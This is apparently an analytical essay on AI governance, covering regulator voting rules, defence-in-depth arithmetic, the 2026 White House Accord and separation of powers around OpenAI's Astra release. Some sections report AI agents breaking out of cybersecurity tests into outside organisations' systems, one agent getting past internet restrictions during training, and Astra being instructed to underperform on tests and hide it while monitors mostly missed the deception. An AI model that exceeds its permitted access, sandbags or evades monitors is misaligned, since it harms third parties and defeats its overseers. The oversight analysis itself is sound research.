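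Some researchers prefer this arrangement to a world agency. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that only distributed networks can respond to AI as fast as it develops. Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) makes a related case for regional forums. These forums represent 62% of the world's economy, and their members work towards shared safety outcomes in ways that suit local needs. Both arguments apply better to the everyday use of AI than to frontier development. Developers do not need approval from any of the international bodies described here to train or release a frontier model, and the patchwork has had years to fill this gap.

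### Ten jurisdictions

A developer is more likely to get a dangerous project approved if it can apply to many regulators and needs only one to agree. Suppose it can apply in ten jurisdictions and keeps applying until one approves. The regulators are competent, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly permitting the project, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one approves is about 40%. A single world authority of the same competence would have a 5% chance of permitting the project.

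Now suppose that any one of the ten regulators can veto a project. A dangerous project then goes ahead only if all ten wrongly approve it, which has a chance of about one in ten trillion. But regulators can also wrongly refuse a sound project, such as a model that would speed up the search for new antibiotics. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will block the project is again about 40%.

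Most possible rules lie between these extremes. The table assumes the same 5% error rate in both directions.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous project goes ahead | Sound project blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | Almost never |
| 2 of 10 | 8.6% | Almost never |
| 6 of 10 | About 3 in a million | About 6 in 100,000 |
| 9 of 10 | Almost never | 8.6% |
| 10 of 10 | Almost never | 40% |
| One world authority | 5% | 5% |

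Under a six-out-of-ten rule, both kinds of mistake become very rare, so ten regulators can do far better than one. But these figures depend heavily on the regulators making their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same safety test, and that test misleads them all 2% of the time, no voting rule can bring the risk below 2%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the first case in the table the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each has to estimate whether it would do more good than harm. Their estimates will differ, and the person with the most favourable one will act. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a dangerous virus. Most think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, after which the others'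 caution makes no difference.

This can happen even if nobody in the group is reckless or selfish. If ten people make unbiased estimates with normally distributed errors, the highest estimate, which decides the matter, will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the truth. Larger groups make the problem worse because their highest estimate tends to be higher.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give some weight to what the group as a whole would decide. The group could vote, or someone acting alone could treat the fact that nobody else has gone ahead as evidence against doing so. The three also point out that the opposite problem arises where any one member can block a project, since the most pessimistic member then decides.

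Frontier AI is currently closest to the top row of the table. A developer needs no approval from other countries to train a model, and in the United States it does not need its own government's approval either. The European Commission can restrict a model on the European market, but it cannot undo the effects of a system that someone else has trained and released. Forum shopping makes this worse, because a developer can look for the most lenient jurisdiction.

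The example assumes that regulators disagree only because they make mistakes, which limits what it can show about any voting rule. Real governments also act on their interests. One might veto a rival's project to slow it down, or permit a dangerous project because it expects the profits while others bear much of the risk. A majority vote protects against one such government but not against six.

### Four designs for central control

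The best-known proposal came from the AI industry. In spring 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee work on superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The OpenAI proposal contained few details, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out how such an agency might operate.

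The authority would write safety standards, check that members followed them and help to share the benefits of AI. At first its staff would compare what companies had published with what they had promised. Later they might monitor data centres remotely, using cryptographic methods to confirm how much work the chips were doing without revealing what they were computing. On-site inspections would come last. Governments would have reason to join because each would learn whether the others were meeting the standards, and poorer members would get help with skills and computing power.

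Belfield argues that the largest AI training runs would be hard to hide because they need so much electricity, in reply to critics who objected that uranium is a physical material and software is not. He estimates that the largest run of 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. A more serious weakness of the nuclear comparison is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the facilities they choose. In AI, the systems most in need of inspection belong to the leading powers. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely than one that includes both countries.

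His second design gives countries a stronger reason to join. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries whose regulation of frontier AI the agency had certified. Few countries would need to take part, because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies each, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A register of who owns the chips could begin with reports from six firms. Hoarding would not help a country for long, because chips go out of date within a few years. To catch smugglers, the regulator could send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply, which would arrive slightly late if someone had moved the chip to another continent.

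The agreement would keep the regulators in all ten jurisdictions but change the decision rule. A lenient government could no longer permit a dangerous project alone, because the project would also need chips from countries that insisted on certification. This makes the agreement the most interesting of the four designs for anyone who wants many centres of authority but worries about the weakest one.

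The agreement would work only as long as frontier models need enormous numbers of chips, and Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would lose much of their point if developers found a way round this. It would also give excluded countries a reason to look for a way round, or to build their own chip industry. Those countries could see the agreement, like the NPT, as a privilege that the strong had awarded themselves. Another problem is that a strict certifier might have to fail the United States, without which the agreement could not exist. This problem has become much worse since Belfield wrote his proposal in September 2024, when an American executive order required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his order of June 2026 leaves pre-release review voluntary.

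A third option is a joint project, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together at highly secure sites. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to technology companies or to one government, and that partners would join to gain access to chips that few could afford on their own. It would reduce the number of decisions to one, so the risk in the example would fall from 40% to 5%. But nobody outside the project could correct its mistakes, and its controllers might abuse it. China would also have a strong motive to start a competing project, and two large blocs racing each other might take more risks than several companies under common rules.

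The last design is a treaty ban. Governments would agree not to train systems above a certain level of computing power or ability, perhaps until researchers could show how to control them, and would let monitors check data centres and stocks of chips. A government might join because it fears losing the race, or fears that nobody would win it, and would accept limits on itself if its rivals did the same. (Whether the danger is great enough to justify such a strict rule is a separate question.)

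The landmine treaty shows how a ban can succeed and why a ban on dangerous AI would be harder. Campaigners got their treaty by going ahead without the United States, Russia and China. It still did a great deal of good, since every country that gives up mines leaves fewer of them in the ground. The benefits of an AI ban would not grow in proportion to its membership. If 190 countries joined and one with a frontier industry did not, that country could still build the system the others had renounced, and with less competition. The ban would also become harder to enforce as researchers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

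### Rivalry between the great powers

All these designs require rivals to cooperate on a technology they regard as a source of military strength. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) argues that better institutions cannot solve this problem, and divides AGI into two kinds. "Low" AGI is commercial, and the idea of a regime complex describes its governance reasonably well. Regulators meet engineers, outside groups audit products, and most of those involved accept that they owe the public some transparency. "High" AGI consists of state systems for war and intelligence. Officials work on these in secret and never deal with their rivals directly, so they have to guess what those rivals intend.

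Max defines a regime complex as a set of institutions that approach one shared problem from different angles. American and Chinese military AI programmes share no such problem, since each exists to defeat the other. The two countries have no shared norms for these programmes, disclose little about what they can do and have no means of verification. Max therefore expects cooperation on commercial AI and unmanaged competition in strategic AI to continue indefinitely, with little effect on each other. If he is right, a treaty might cover chatbots but not the strategic systems that matter most.

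His main precedent does not support so much confidence. He cites research on relations between the European Union and Russia, which kept trading gas through years of political crisis, and calls this a stable equilibrium. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, EU countries cut their imports of Russian gas by well over half. Strategic conflict did spread to commerce, and American restrictions on selling chips to China suggest that the same can happen in AI. The Cold War poses the opposite problem for his argument. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, while each was still preparing to destroy the other. They checked compliance with satellites and intelligence, as Belfield notes, because the Soviet government would not accept inspectors. Deep distrust ruled out some kinds of verification but not all. Satellites can detect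 very large data centres as well as missile silos, though AI models themselves are harder to detect.

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had started. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and said they were still establishing the incident channel.

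On 19 November President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The agreement concerns the kind of AI that Max places beyond the reach of institutions, so he seems wrong to think that rivals cannot even discuss it. But either government would find it very hard to tell from outside whether a person had really made a decision in the other's command centre, which supports his point about verification.

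Talks and warnings also leave each government free to permit whatever it likes, so they do not move frontier AI out of the top row of the table. A working incident channel could still be valuable if an AI system in one country began attacking computers in the other, because a quick call might persuade the second government that the attack was an accident and not an act of war.

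## Layers of oversight and how they fail together

Layered oversight is a series of checks on the same hazard, each of which should catch what the one before it missed. A developer might test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, an outside evaluator might repeat the test, a regulator might review the results, and monitors might watch for misuse after release. How much safety this adds depends on whether the checks fail for different reasons. If ten regulators all rely on one misleading safety test, no voting rule can correct the mistake, and checks inside a single country or company can share a weakness in the same way.

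### From reactors to Swiss cheese

Engineers call this approach defence in depth, a military term that the nuclear industry took over. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, set out the standard five-level version in 1996. Good design and careful construction should prevent faults. If a fault occurs, instruments should detect it and controls should return the reactor to normal. Emergency cooling and similar systems should deal with the accidents that designers foresaw. In a worse accident, operators should limit the damage to the core and keep radioactive material inside the building. If any escapes, the authorities should shelter or evacuate the people nearby.

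Each level is designed on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, so an operator who is completely confident in the cooling system still needs an evacuation plan.

In the 1990s, the British psychologist James Reason developed a model of how accidents get through such defences, in which each defence is a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes open, close and move as equipment wears out and staff change, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Reason distinguished active failures, such as an operator's slip, from latent conditions, such as understaffing or a badly written procedure, which designers and managers create long beforehand. A slip usually opens a hole in one slice, but a latent condition can open holes in several and go unnoticed for years.

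The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had a latent condition of this kind, because it stood too low on the coast to be safe from the largest tsunamis. When an earthquake cut off its outside power in March 2011, the backup diesel generators started. The tsunami then disabled twelve of the thirteen generators, or the equipment that connected them. More generators in the same basements would have flooded too.

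### Checks and stacks

Writers on AI governance also use "layer" to mean a level in a stack, where each level has its own rules. Urs Gasser and Virgílio Almeida proposed a well-known model of this kind in 2017, with a technical layer for data and algorithms, an ethical layer for principles, and a social and legal layer for institutions and legislation.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) offers a more practical stack of five layers: laws, standards, procedures for assessing an AI system, tools for doing the assessment, and certification. For example, if a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standards organisation defines fairness and writes a procedure for assessing it, researchers build software to measure it, and an auditor certifies the result. The framework is good for finding gaps. When Agarwal and Nene applied it to AI incident reporting, they found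 that most jurisdictions had no legal duty to report, no standard categories and no systematic procedure, though California and New York have since passed laws on reporting.

In a five-level stack, each level depends on the one above it, so five levels do not give five chances to catch a mistake. If the standard defines fairness badly, the auditor will certify unfair systems. If each level independently has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, the chance of an error somewhere in the stack is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and it rises with each added level. Adding independent checks on the same hazard instead lowers the chance that it gets through. Five such checks, each with a 5% chance of missing the hazard, would all miss it about three times in ten million.

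### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose, for illustration, that four checks each miss 20% of the dangerous models they examine. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all four miss a given dangerous model is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 16 in 10,000.

Nuclear engineers would ask what the checks have in common before accepting that figure. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several checks at once, as the tsunami did. The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, is a simple way to account for such failures. It divides each check's failures into those that affect only that check and a share, called beta, that affect all the checks together.

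If beta is a tenth, 2% of dangerous models (a tenth of 20%) get past every check for a shared reason. Each check also misses 18% for unrelated reasons, and the chance that all four miss the same model this way is 0.18⁴, or about 0.1%. The total is about 2.1%, so about 210 of the 10,000 models would get through, thirteen times as many as before.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
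|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.02% |

A fifth check barely helps, because the total risk cannot fall below the shared 2%, however many checks there are. Halving beta would reduce the risk with four checks to about 1.1%. A regulator with money for one more check might therefore do better to spend it on making the existing four less alike.

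For AI, the shared 2% might be models with a dangerous ability that no known test reveals, or models that behave well whenever they detect a test. It might also come from a deadline that rushes every tester.

The model is crude, since a real fault might defeat only two of the four checks. Its result also depends heavily on beta. If beta were 1%, four checks would miss about 0.35% of dangerous models, and if it were 30%, about 6%. Nuclear engineers can estimate beta from decades of records on pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for AI oversight. Anyone who claims that four layers make AI safe is assuming something about beta, usually without stating it.

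### How an extra check can reduce safety

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundancy can do harm as well as too little good. Adding guards at a nuclear site can stop more attackers, but each guard is also another person who might steal nuclear material or let a thief in. Adding outside evaluators of an AI model creates a similar risk, because a thorough test may require deep access to the model. If each evaluator had an independent 1% chance of leaking the model's weights, ten evaluators would create a 9.6% chance of at least one leak.

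People may also work less carefully when they know others are checking, which Sagan called social shirking. A company's testers might leave the hard cases to the auditor, while the auditor assumes the testers have dealt with them. In the example with a tenth of failures shared, three checks miss 2.6% of dangerous models. Suppose adding a fourth made everyone less careful, so that each check missed 30% instead of 20%. The four together would then miss 3.5%, so the extra check would have made the company less safe.

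Sagan also worried that an organisation that feels well protected may become overconfident and take bigger risks. Each booster joint on the space shuttle had two rubber seals. Managers knew that hot gas had damaged the first seal on earlier flights, but the second reassured them. On a cold morning in January 1986, both seals failed in one joint, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke up. A developer with four layers of oversight might likewise release a model that it would have held back with only one.

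The usual way to keep checks from failing together is to make them different in kind. Many reactors can shut down either by inserting control rods or by injecting a boron solution, so the boron can still work if a fault jams the rods. In AI, one team could test what a model can do, another could examine its internal workings, and a third could watch how customers use it.

Diverse layers of oversight are less likely to fail from the same cause, but diversity is hard to achieve. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each version and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult. AI evaluators who trained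 in the same few laboratories and use the same published tests could easily miss the same problems.

Diversity among checks does less to prevent shirking and may even encourage overconfidence, since a varied set looks more reassuring. Surprise tests could help with both problems. Airport security services send staff through checkpoints with fake weapons, and an AI regulator could similarly give evaluators a model with a known dangerous ability to see who finds it.

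Sagan's argument is a good reason to doubt the value of a fourth or fifth check, but it only weakly supports relying on a single check. One check misses 20% of dangerous models, while two miss 5.2% even if they share a tenth of their failures. The second check would therefore have to cause a lot of shirking or leaking to leave everyone worse off.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence explicitly uses the language of layers. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, six executives signed it with President Trump in September 2026: Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Many more attended, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's Satya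 Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos among those who did not sign. Some lists give SpaceX or SpaceXAI in place of xAI, but this is the same signatory.

The text begins with the companies' own responsibility, and the four layers follow from it. IANS quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

| Layer | Task | Who receives its reports |
|---|---|---|
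| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Board committee |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Board committee |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Board committee |
| Board committee | Oversee the process and make sure the company fixes problems | No outside body |

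Only the internal controls deal directly with the model. The internal team and the auditor mainly examine those controls, and the board committee reads what the others write. If a company never thought to monitor a particular danger, both the team and the auditor could truthfully report that every control was working as intended. The Accord is therefore closer to a chain of supervision than to four separate chances to catch a dangerous model, and multiplying four miss rates would greatly exaggerate its protection. An outside evaluator who tested the model afresh would add a real second check, which the Accord's wording permits but does not require.

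According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the Accord contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. It also lacks qualifications for auditors, rules on their independence, a testing method, and any duty to publish the results. The company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The Accord does not specify what a board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem, so a committee could read an alarming report, ask management to work on the problem, and let the release go ahead.

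The government has since added some deadlines. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). According to Reuters, it met the signatories on 3 December, and they agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their auditors are due by the end of December, so an auditor could start work a month before there are any agreed minimum standards to audit against. This gap matters little if the auditor spends January learning how the company works, but more if the first report is due straight away.

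The signatories will also meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Common standards would make the companies' audits easier to compare, but they would also give all six companies the same blind spots, and so raise beta across the industry. Standardising how auditors report their findings, while letting them choose different tests, would keep most of the benefit.

The best defence of the Accord is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay relevant longer than rules on how to build a model. The Accord also leaves room for stronger measures: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026),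 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that a signatory that breaks its commitments could face claims for unfair or deceptive practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act against a public company for misleading investors. The text applies its four layers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", so customers might write them into contracts, and courts might treat them as reasonable care even for companies that never signed. These outside checks would usually come after the harm, but judges, customers and securities regulators have different interests from a developer's staff and are less likely to share their mistakes.

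### The 2026 agent incidents

The Accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, got into the systems of real organisations. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed incidents, including four at Anthropic. Several of the agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests at the time. Sagan's warning that a safety measure can itself cause an accident applies directly, because the organisations harmed had no part in the tests.

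The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Other incidents took much longer to discover. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary that draws on press reports, describes two more cases at OpenAI. One of its agents broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. Others accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC in the middle of the year, and OpenAI did not notice. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to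 Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Incident | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | The victim disclosed the attack | About a week until OpenAI identified its agents |
| OpenAI and Australian Medicare, June | OpenAI learned of it in August | Until 10 September for the Australian government |
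| OpenAI and US government websites, mid-2026 | Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions | Until late September for OpenAI's public confirmation |
| Anthropic and three organisations, from April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches | Up to about three months until disclosure |

Anthropic's three breaches share a broad cause, badly configured tests. There is much less reason to trace the failures at Anthropic and OpenAI to a single contractor or faulty setting. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own internal evaluation. A contractor shared with Anthropic is therefore an unlikely explanation. But both companies tested agents' hacking abilities and relied on a barrier between the test and the outside world. When that barrier failed, the test became a real intrusion,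 and the company's monitoring did not always catch it.

Pressure to release models quickly may have weakened several of OpenAI's checks at once. Months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees warned managers that new models were not adequately monitored during tests, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Görgen summarises. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If this account is right, staff had already found the gap in monitoring, and the failure was in how managers responded. In Reason's terms, the schedule was a latent condition, since it could lead engineers to set up a test carelessly, monitors to skip a review and managers to dismiss a complaint at the same time.

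A board committee like the one the Accord describes might have helped, because the employees' warning could have reached directors who were not responsible for the schedule. But the warning might not have reached the committee, which receives reports from the teams that run and check the controls. The Accord gives individual employees no right to go to it directly. California's SB 53, by contrast, protects employees who raise concerns.

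Outsiders found or revealed two of the four incidents in the table, and neither Hugging Face nor Transluce depended on OpenAI's internal monitoring. This supports the reply to Sagan, since people outside a company are less likely to share its assumptions. But outsiders can also miss intrusions, and they usually see them only after they have happened. Outsiders are better suited to discovering that internal checks have failed than to replacing those checks.

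Companies have also caught some incidents themselves. Anthropic found that its own models had misused government websites. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an OpenAI agent got past the internet restrictions on a training run on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within days. It then paused other work on its most capable models. This response was much faster than the one to the Medicare breach, but the new intrusion came only weeks after OpenAI had announced better safeguards.

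Oversight was weakest after discovery. The Accord has no equivalent of a nuclear plant's plans to warn its neighbours. Görgen reports that OpenAI sent its notice of the Medicare breach to a public mailbox, and days later left the case off a list of incidents published with its own reporting protocol. Australian officials could not look for stolen data or close the gap in their defences until somebody told them about it. In October the Super Intelligence Force declared a duty to notify, which still carries no stated penalty.

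Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, and one of its tasks would be to define how developers report incidents. This reporting could give victims faster and clearer warnings than they got in 2026. But the companies whose agents caused the incidents would also decide which ones to report, so a government would still need its own way to hear from victims and independent researchers.

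## Dividing rule-making, testing, permission and enforcement

A company judges its own conduct when it decides which of its incidents to report, or when it writes a danger threshold and then rules on whether its model has crossed it. The traditional remedy is separation of powers, which gives different governance functions to different bodies so that none holds them all.

### Montesquieu, Madison and the single agency

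The French judge Montesquieu set out the classic version of this idea in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He distinguished the powers to make laws, to carry them out and to judge crimes and disputes, and he warned that liberty would end if one person or assembly held all three. Someone who makes and applies a law can write it to target a particular person, and if he also judges complaints about how he applied it, he can always rule in his own favor.

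Critics of the proposed US Constitution complained that it mixed these powers, since the president could veto laws and the Senate could try officials. In *Federalist* 47, a 1788 newspaper essay, James Madison agreed that putting all the powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", but he read Montesquieu as objecting only when one branch held the whole power of another. In *Federalist* 51 he added that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", which meant giving the officials in each branch the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches.

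Under strict separation, each body keeps to its own function and may not interfere with anyone else's. France applied this to its courts in August 1790, when a law forbade judges to interfere with the administration, so for much of the next century people with a complaint against an official had to take it to the administration itself. Checks and balances, such as a veto or an appeal to a court, let one body block, review or remove another, which requires their functions to overlap somewhat. A strictly separate AI tester could only publish an alarming result, while a tester with a check could also make the regulator reconsider a release.

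Many American agencies write rules, investigate breaches and decide cases. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 let them keep all three powers but separated functions among their staff. In a formal hearing, an employee who investigated or prosecuted a case may not help decide it. The rule exempts an agency's heads, who can approve an investigation and later decide the case. It also exempts applications for a first licence, which seemed closer to making policy than to accusing anyone. Permission to release a new AI model would be a first licence. If Congress created an AI agency and added nothing to the 1946 act's requirements, officials who had spent months working with a developer could also decide on its application.

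A regime can have many centres of authority without separating powers inside any of them. Montesquieu criticised the Italian republics of his day, which were independent states, because a single body in each held legislative, executive and judicial power. Frontier developers are in a similar position, since each makes most of the decisions about its own models. A customer who distrusts one developer can switch to another, but someone whose bank is attacked with an OpenAI model is not protected by Anthropic making its decisions separately.

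### The Atomic Energy Commission

For twenty years one American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed private companies to own reactors, gave it both jobs. In 1961 the AEC put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and regulation.

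The arrangement broke down over emergency cooling, which should flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe bursts. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, most of the water never reached the core. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from government laboratories voiced doubts about the AEC's cooling rules, and some said the agency had discouraged them from speaking up. Bad news about cooling threatened the reactor programme that the AEC was supposed to promote, so the public had reason to doubt the agency even when it correctly said a reactor was safe.

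Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The conflict of interest was only one reason for the split. After the 1973 oil crisis, politicians also wanted an agency that could concentrate on energy research, so the split benefited the promoters of nuclear power too.

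The NRC inherited most of its staff and habits from the AEC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC and that, as it stood, it could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. Congress had removed the conflicting duty to promote the industry, but that alone did not produce a good regulator. Pressure to promote the industry can also return. A 2024 act told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and a May 2025 executive order gave it 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors.

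The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety made the same principle an international duty. Members must ensure an "effective separation" between the nuclear regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. They must also give the regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The treaty has no penalties, and members enforce it mainly by reviewing one another's reports. Japan joined, yet its safety agency remained inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012, when the country created an independent regulator after the Fukushima accident.

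### Three ways to divide the functions for AI

A frontier developer has a greater conflict of interest than the AEC had, because it earns money from the product it is judging. The table compares how three arrangements handle this conflict: OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body.

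| Function | GPT-6 Astra | EU regime | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | OpenAI wrote the danger threshold | Parliament and member states passed the AI Act; the Commission adds detail | No binding safety rules for model developers |
| Testing | OpenAI, plus outsiders it invited | The developer; the AI Office can run its own tests | The institute, on models that companies submit |
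| Permitting | OpenAI's leadership | The developer; the AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model later | The developer |
| Enforcing | OpenAI; California can penalise breaches of its published plan | The Commission, through its AI Office | Nobody, as regards the institute's findings |
| Reviewing decisions | No outside appeal against release | Court of Justice | No binding decision to review |
| Investigating incidents | OpenAI, with a duty to report some to California | The developer reports; the AI Office can investigate | The institute can study them but cannot demand evidence |

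### How OpenAI classified and released Astra

OpenAI first published its rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one requires. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

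On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had, and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also attributes the Critical rating to OpenAI itself.

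OpenAI's staff ran most of the tests described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one, Astra had to break into a widely used web browser without expert advice. It took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The UK institute examined whether people could still monitor Astra's reasoning. It had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about how well the model could be monitored overall.

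An internal Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership, which did not need any outside body to agree, decided that the safeguards were good enough.

In judging itself, OpenAI rated Astra more severely than Irregular's results alone would have required. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back a larger run until 28 August. These decisions complicate the argument in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) that a developer's oversight of itself is not governance at all. Sawaf compares it to a football team refereeing its own match, or drivers issuing their own licences. He is right that a self-issued licence gives the public no independent assurance. But a definition of governance cannot settle whether self-imposed rules change a company's behaviour, and in this case they did.

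Sawaf's stronger point is the practical one that oversight that depends on a developer's cooperation becomes less reliable as the stakes rise, because the developer can withdraw it. He cites a March 2023 open letter that asked developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months, which none of them did. OpenAI did pause in 2026, but it chose the length of the pause and the conditions for ending it.

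The power to write the rules matters most for dangers that OpenAI concluded Astra did *not* pose at the Critical level. In biology, the company retired two of its three earlier tests for that level and added three new ones. It set provisional pass marks after internal discussions and, for the new tests, a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra did not reach the mark on any of the four tests now in use. OpenAI had good reasons for changing the tests. In one old test, for example, early versions of a model had worked out part of the answer from a variable's name. Still, the same organisation chose and ran the tests, set the pass marks and benefited from the result. Montesquieu warned about this combination, which is a problem even if everyone involved is honest.

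OpenAI also instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous knowledge and coding, and to hide that it was doing so. OpenAI's monitors usually missed the deception, and the company candidly reported that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. It had to decide for itself whether the other test results were reliable enough to justify releasing its own product. An independent judge might have questioned whether they were, or might have accepted OpenAI's view that Astra was unlikely to behave this way without instructions.

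California's SB 53 provides one outside check by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But OpenAI still writes its own framework and can make material changes to it if it publishes the changes and its reasons.

### The European Union's regime

The EU's AI Act divides the functions much further. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed it. Developers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, meaning risk of serious harm across the EU, must test those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

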